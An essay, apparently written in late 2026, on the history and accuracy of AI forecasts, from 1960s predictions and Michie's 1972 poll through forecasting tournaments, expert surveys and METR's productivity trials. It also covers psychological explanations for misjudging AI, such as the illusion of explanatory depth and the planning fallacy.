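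The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as able to roam the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had expected the work to take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range dates from 1981, so it is unclear what he believed in 1970.

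Cautious people attract less attention. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, yet in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a 1961 panel discussion and was not persuaded. The vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

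### Michie's survey

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, reported a 1972 poll that was closer to a fair sample. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty, so almost three quarters put human-level AI more than two decades away.

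Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents in Michie's poll, while the main collection of AI forecasts contains only eleven other predictions made before 1980. Judging the period by its published predictions therefore leaves out about 85% of the forecasters. Grace also notes that the poll's median answer, fifty years, was longer than the median in almost every survey since.

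About 59% of the respondents turned out to have been too early, because the fifty years ran out in 2022 without a machine that matched an adult across the board. In 2015 Grace could say that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The respondents leaned optimistic, but most were much less so than Good or Simon. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and the pollsters don't seem to have asked how confident people were.

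Researchers may also have had reasons to sound cautious. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at Lake Como to discuss threats that machine intelligence might pose. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of that meeting, argues that the participants were disingenuous when they called it too early to speculate about social effects, and that threats to their funding were part of the reason. Researchers who worry that talk of thinking machines will frighten funders have an incentive to predict later dates. Applying this explanation to the poll is speculative, because the poll covered many more people.

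Public statements have continued to predict earlier dates than surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from the research project where Grace works, compares surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the comparisons showed this gap. The earliest forecasters predicted shorter times even than other people who made public statements. All six predictions from before 1980 in this cleaned-up collection were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

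Muehlhauser found only three published individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992 in the same collection, even though that period included the boom of the 1980s. The excitement during the boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers coined "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn their colleagues about inflated expectations.

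### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed a collection of predictions instead of relying on single quotations. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

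A popular joke holds that AI is always about twenty years away, and Armstrong and Sotala's data gave it some support. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The data gave little support to another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The conclusion that drew the most attention was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed.

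All 15 failed forecasts predicted human-level AI too early, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists. Any field with a big unreached goal will therefore accumulate failed optimistic forecasts, however pessimistic most of its members are.

The sample was also odd. A survey of dozens of people could count as one prediction, the same as a remark in an interview. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, 65 predictions remained. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of them to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

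Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had one called "expert authority", which recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. In that column, 62 entries were marked and 33 were not, exactly the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Good and several others were in both groups because they had cited reasons for one prediction and relied on authority for another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

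Armstrong then recalculated the figures using AI Impacts' grouping of people by occupation. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth. The last column gives AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
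| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, although they are tiny, with fewer than ten people among the "others". AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect success in 10 to 25 years. They might know more about the problem, or they might have chosen it because they already thought it solvable. The table can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show who was more accurate, because that requires questions that already have answers, and most of the dates lie in the future. Even the original version compared only how far ahead people were looking.

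### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

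The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted high school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. As Brier scores on a single question, these come to 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Both groups also expected too little on three AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

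| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them, so they are more fairly counted as one large miss than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen.

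The same people expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. They erred in both directions, so general optimism or pessimism can't explain their errors. Part of the reason may be that developers can train a new language model in months, while a carbon capture plant takes years to plan and build, but the tournament provided no way to test this.

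Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than members of the public. But individuals did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

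### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI developments, asked people to forecast the year ahead in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses. Respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were probably among the people most optimistic about how fast AI would advance.

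| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
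| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks because some respondents had the help of a newer result. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the organizers updated their reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. Forecasting a rise from 24% to 40% in a year is much less daring than forecasting a rise from 2% to 40%. Still, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, with Cybench the main exception.

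The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year by December. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

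Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but respondents had none of the skill on them that they had shown on benchmarks. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than those who expected it later.

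### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven important unsolved problems and offered a prize for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, so the other six were a natural test of how much people thought AI could achieve.

The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organizations who answer regular surveys. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of the 277 who took part in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

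These figures are close to what the historical record alone would suggest. If people solve one problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Starting from the survey date, that comes to about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. So for dates up to about 2030, the median expert gave AI roughly the same chance as the old record implies for all mathematicians. Many of the experts who gave low chances cited that record. Those who gave high chances pointed to AI's Olympiad gold and its rising FrontierMath scores, and often to a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

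In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that formal validation could take several years. Even if the solution stands, one success doesn't refute a 10% forecast, and the experts disagreed widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that a quarter of them put the chance for 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Some low answers may also reflect the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. Several respondents thought this made the 2027 deadline almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do.

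In December 2024 AI Impacts ran a larger survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and their forecasts are harder to excuse. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, but the Navier–Stokes solution appeared less than two years after the survey. A respondent who thought a solution was as likely as not by 2054 could still have allowed a small chance of one by 2026. But researchers who had taken an early solution seriously would have chosen a much earlier date.

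The same survey gives reason to doubt how carefully people had thought about such dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people as 2042, twelve years before their date for the mathematical problem. Their median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2098. The first two dates can be reconciled, since the problem might take even superhuman machines years to solve. The 56-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is much harder to defend, and it suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers.

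About 10% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, and Portfolio reports that people at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. AI researchers had also been moving the date for "every task" earlier, whereas fusion researchers kept pushing their date back for decades. The AI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

### Todd's scorecard

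Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, reviewed his and others' forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that almost everybody had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, with company leaders the main exception. On FrontierMath, Todd had forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the LEAP panel expected. The median LEAP expert had forecast 75% by 2030. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

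Two of Todd's reasons for undershooting are useful beyond his own case. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also thought about benchmark scores by adding when he should have been multiplying. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and stands at 10% some time later. Somebody who adds expects 12% a year after that, while somebody who notices that the score doubled expects 20%. (Doubling can't continue once the score gets near 100%, of course.)

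Most of Todd's figures hold up against their sources, but some need qualifying:

- **FrontierMath in 2025.** Todd's 40% agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%.
- **Length of software tasks.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long they take a human expert. Todd says that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached this in April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8. At that point only the public's forecast had definitely been too low, although nearly eight months of the year remained.
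- **AI at work.** Todd says most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP respondents saw a starting figure of 2%, which economists later revised to about 4.1% for November 2024. Much of this apparent miss could therefore come from bad data rather than from bad judgment about AI.
- **Who did worst.** Todd ranks superforecasters below experts. That was true of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. By spring 2026, though, superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030.

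These corrections weaken the pattern somewhat but don't reverse it. A bigger limitation is that many of the questions measure the same thing. When AI progress speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue tend to be too low at the same time, so a dozen underestimates in 18 months are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones would be. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. His forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out to be too high.

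### Confident denials and loud promises

In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said of the institute's prize problems, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious". OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution fifteen months later. Todd counts a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, among the few that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

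Claims that computers can't do something also have a long history. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a book that computers could not translate languages properly because translation takes intuition. Muehlhauser found the argument unpersuasive because Taube gave little reason to think a computer couldn't have something like intuition. Muehlhauser judges the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI methods of the day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote as if it applied to digital computers in general, and that broader claim would have failed.

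Nobody has collected denials that AI could do something as thoroughly as Armstrong and Sotala collected predictions, so the share of those denials that turn out to be wrong is unknown. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarizes the latest report of an expert panel that reviews AI every five years. The panel lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that people had thought were beyond AI's reach.

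Several prominent predictions of rapid AI progress failed during the same period. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, all because they expected too much too soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and the other three missed predictions came from heads of AI companies. The one correct prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal.

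The Ledger gives the impression that people overestimate AI, while Todd gives the opposite impression. Both could be describing their samples correctly. The Ledger looks for predictions that attract attention, and bold promises attract more of it than cautious ones, while the panels and surveys ask everyone the same question. The quotations from the 1960s and Michie's poll differ in the same way.

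### Which way the errors ran

Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer chess champion was 30 years too early. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes, which will be 28 years too late if OpenAI's solution holds up. A Millennium Prize problem is harder than chess by any ordinary standard, so if difficulty alone made people expect too much, forecasters should have overestimated progress more in mathematics than in chess.

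The same people forecast results on all five AI Digest benchmarks at the same time. Their median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where models started with the highest percentage score. On FrontierMath, where models started with the lowest, the median forecast was within a point of the result. This is the reverse of the hard–easy effect, although five benchmarks are too few to establish a rule. In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters expected too little progress on the Olympiad and too much on carbon capture. Both problems were hard, so difficulty does not explain the difference.

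This fits Moore and Healy's model, in which the direction of the error depends on whether a task turns out harder or easier than expected. Chess, hydrogen and radiology proved harder than forecasters expected, and Olympiad mathematics proved easier for machines. We can't predict the direction of the error just from knowing that a problem is hard, because forecasters usually know that too.

Yudkowsky's explanation, that people easily come to believe they understand AI, fits these cases better, as long as it applies to doubters as well as enthusiasts. Enthusiasts may promise to build intelligence in ten years because they think they know how it works, and doubters who think they know what machines lack may call a correct forecast a fantasy.

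## Why people think they understand AI better than they do

Yudkowsky says little about why people overrate their understanding of AI, beyond his remark about picturing other minds as human. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) blames the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment on four fallacies: that progress on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence, that things people find easy are easy for machines, that words like "read" and "learn" accurately describe what programs do, and that intelligence is all in the brain. How people plan and what they stand to gain from a bold claim probably matter too.

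### Why thinking feels simple

In the summer of 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, proposed that a group of students build a significant part of a visual system for a computer. Researchers were still working on the problem decades later. People see without trying, so they don't notice how much work the brain is doing.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, was that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution and run mostly unconsciously, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. A programmer who wants to copy a skill starts from the steps she notices herself taking, so she leaves the steps she doesn't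 notice out of her estimate of the work. Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time you need to recognize your mother, but that kind of recognition turned out to be one of the hard problems.

The paradox is less reliable as a general rule. It draws attention to tasks where people and machines differ, but many tasks are easy for both or hard for both. It also describes the AI methods of its time. Deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, later brought rapid progress in recognizing images and speech.

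In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people understand how things work as well as they think they do. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, they then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and researchers have since found it in experts too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

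Some participants may have misread the question and first rated how well they could use a zipper, not how well they understood its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it, not to hear about radio waves. Such a misreading would make the laboratory result less impressive, but it is a very natural mistake to make about thinking, because everyone can think without being able to explain fully how they do it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that all scientific explanations are incomplete, which makes it doubtful that incompleteness alone amounts to an illusion. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their own ratings, and they would have had little reason to if they had already known the limits of their knowledge.

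Applying the findings about zippers to minds is still an inference. *The Flatland Fallacy* makes the related argument that psychologists, who belong to the species they study, can mistake a simple story about behavior for understanding.

Writing a program is a strict version of Rozenblit and Keil's test, because a computer won't fill in a step the programmer left out. Researchers who tried to program vision by hand found how little of it they could explain. Training a neural network largely removes the test, because its builders can get it to work without knowing how it does. Mitchell quotes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research calling such work "a kind of alchemy". The builders know a great deal about how to make these systems, which is easy to confuse with knowing what the systems will be able to do.

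### Driverless cars and the first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success as the first part of a continuous path to the goal. Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to counting a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress toward a Moon landing.

Some early results with driverless cars were very impressive. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that did about 98% of the steering itself. In 2004 no vehicle got much further than seven miles in a 142-mile desert race held by the Pentagon's research agency. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Anyone who extrapolated from those two races would have expected driverless taxis very soon.

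Mitchell lists some of the promises that followed:

- In 2015 a headline in *The Guardian* told readers that they would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020.
- In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.
- In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised more than a million cars with full self-driving within a year.

Several carmakers had also chosen 2020, and none of these predictions came true.

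Part of the trouble is that a demonstration provides much less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a serious failure on every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rates that a clean run can rule out with 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Driving 132 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates worse than about one every 44 miles. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so showing by driving alone that a car is at least that safe would take about 240 million miles without a death. On almost any trip, a passenger couldn't tell a car that fails every 10,000 miles from one that fails every 10 million, but a lot of the engineering work goes into getting from the first to the second.

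The predicted dates were wrong, but the goal was reachable. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving about 50,000 paid robotaxi rides a week in May 2024. In 2026 it reported more than 500,000 a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and it now operates in 15 markets. Three of them, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, opened to the public in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). An investor site's overview, *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars and counts eight cities for Tesla's service and one for Amazon's. According to the same overview, Waymo first announced the half-million figure in March and hasn't published a higher one since, despite adding five areas. The cars stay within set service areas, so the service is still far from the permanent back seat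 that *The Guardian* described.

So the demonstrations were first steps, and anyone who took the missed dates as proof of a dead end was wrong too. Chess programs also followed a fairly continuous path from Deep Thought to Deep Blue. One of Mitchell's examples of the fallacy is the description of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a step toward general intelligence. That description looks much more reasonable now than when she wrote. Bar-Hillel was right that an early success doesn't prove the rest of the path exists, but his warning doesn't help anyone judge, while the work is under way, whether an approach can reach its goal.

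### Loaded names and fluent output

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues labeled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treated the labels as descriptions. He called these labels "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything.

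Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. By 2021 machines had outscored humans on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", and news headlines claimed that computers were getting better than people at reading. But many of these tests allowed shortcuts, statistical patterns that led to the right answer without the skill in the test's name. There is still a gap between benchmark scores and the abilities they suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

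Fluent output can mislead people even without a flattering label. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and turned the sentence into a question. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to go on. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew it was only a program, but she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with a mind because its replies read like a person's.

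Comparing programs with people is understandable. For most of history only people could hold a conversation, so fluent talk was strong evidence of a mind. In a talk summarized in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell treated analogy as central to intelligence and overestimating AI as one way analogy can go wrong.

There is fairly little evidence that loaded names and fluency lead to bad forecasts. McDermott and Weizenbaum gave telling examples, but neither compared the forecasts of researchers who used loaded names with those of researchers who didn't. Weizenbaum knew exactly how ELIZA worked, and people's reactions to it alarmed him, which suggests that technical knowledge offers some protection against being misled.

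### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for underestimating how long a project will take despite knowing that similar projects have run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in 1994 among 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days, or 27.4 if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. They took an average of 55.5 days, a week longer than their average worst-case estimate, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

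In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. The students mostly described how they planned to do it and rarely mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. When they explained why they had finished late in the past, they tended to blame one-off circumstances. Their optimism disappeared when the researchers made them connect their past experience to the new prediction.

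A plan leaves out the delays nobody thought of, and the steps it includes are less likely to all go smoothly than they seem. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone who pictures the steps one at a time, each going normally, will probably feel much more confident than that. The Dartmouth proposal for a two-month study by ten men reads much like such a plan.

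The students had written long papers before, but nobody in 1955 had built a thinking machine, so AI researchers had fewer past cases to learn from. A bigger problem with applying the planning fallacy to AI is that it makes people expect results too early, while recent AI forecasters mostly expected them too late. Buehler and colleagues may have found part of the reason when they asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish a task, and the observers guessed too late. Most expert panelists are observers of projects inside a few companies, and Todd found that the leaders of those companies were the main exception to the recent underestimates. But the leaders had also seen results that outsiders hadn't, which could explain the difference just as well.

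### Funding and publicity

Bold claims attract money and headlines in AI, as they do in fusion. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be aware that it existed.

Funding can distort the public record even when every researcher is honest. If ten researchers disagree about how fast their field will move and funders back the three most hopeful, those three will write most of the press releases. Quotation can have a similar effect. In 1961 Shannon said he confidently expected something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, but in 1963 he was cautious. A writer can present him as an enthusiast or a skeptic by choosing which statement to quote.

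The rewards for overconfident claims can also turn into penalties. At a 1984 panel, McDermott said that if expectations stayed too high and autonomous vehicles failed to arrive, funding could collapse, startups could fail, and researchers could rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. Funding did collapse a few years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

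People also make very high estimates in private, so incentives can't explain everything. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, informal polls at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that staff with access to its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. The first figure describes individual employees' output, while the second describes the company's rate of progress. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

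Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had good reason to impress investors. Yet it had published a speed-up of 1.7 times, slightly lower than METR's estimate, which included newer, unreleased models. The most extravagant number came from an internal poll. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

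### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a tool every day corrects a wrong impression of it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. They first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. Becker and colleagues also offered 88 experts in economics and machine learning at least $50 each for an accurate forecast of the result.

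They measured the effect of AI as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, after adjusting for how hard the tasks were:

| | Effect of AI on time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
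| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers had been wrong by 43 percentage points, and experience brought them only four points closer to the truth. The experts, who could earn money for accuracy, were even further off.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and never finds out if the guess was right. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said that the work took less effort, and it would be easy to mistake that for speed.

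These results concern tools from early 2025 and developers who knew their projects so well that AI had relatively little to add. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing to other programmers or later models. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% slower.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. Ten returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers in 4% less, although both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. The true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those asked said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. A pilot in November compared two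 models with each other, rather than AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them have remained high. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They thought it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. For March 2025, during the first trial, they remembered a gain of 1.3 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.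 If programmers' beliefs about AI are now more accurate, it is probably because the tools improved, not because programmers got better at judging them.

### Mitchell's argument five years later

Some of what Mitchell wrote about AI in 2021 is out of date. She thought the field was advancing in relatively narrow areas, with systems that often couldn't transfer what they had learned to new tasks. Progress since then is hard to call narrow. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in many kinds of work, is a reasonable check on this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system at the benchmark's release matched or beat the human's work on 2.5% of projects, and that Fable 5 later managed 15.8%. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* reports that its successor, Fable 5.2,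 had reached 41.25% by November 2026. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

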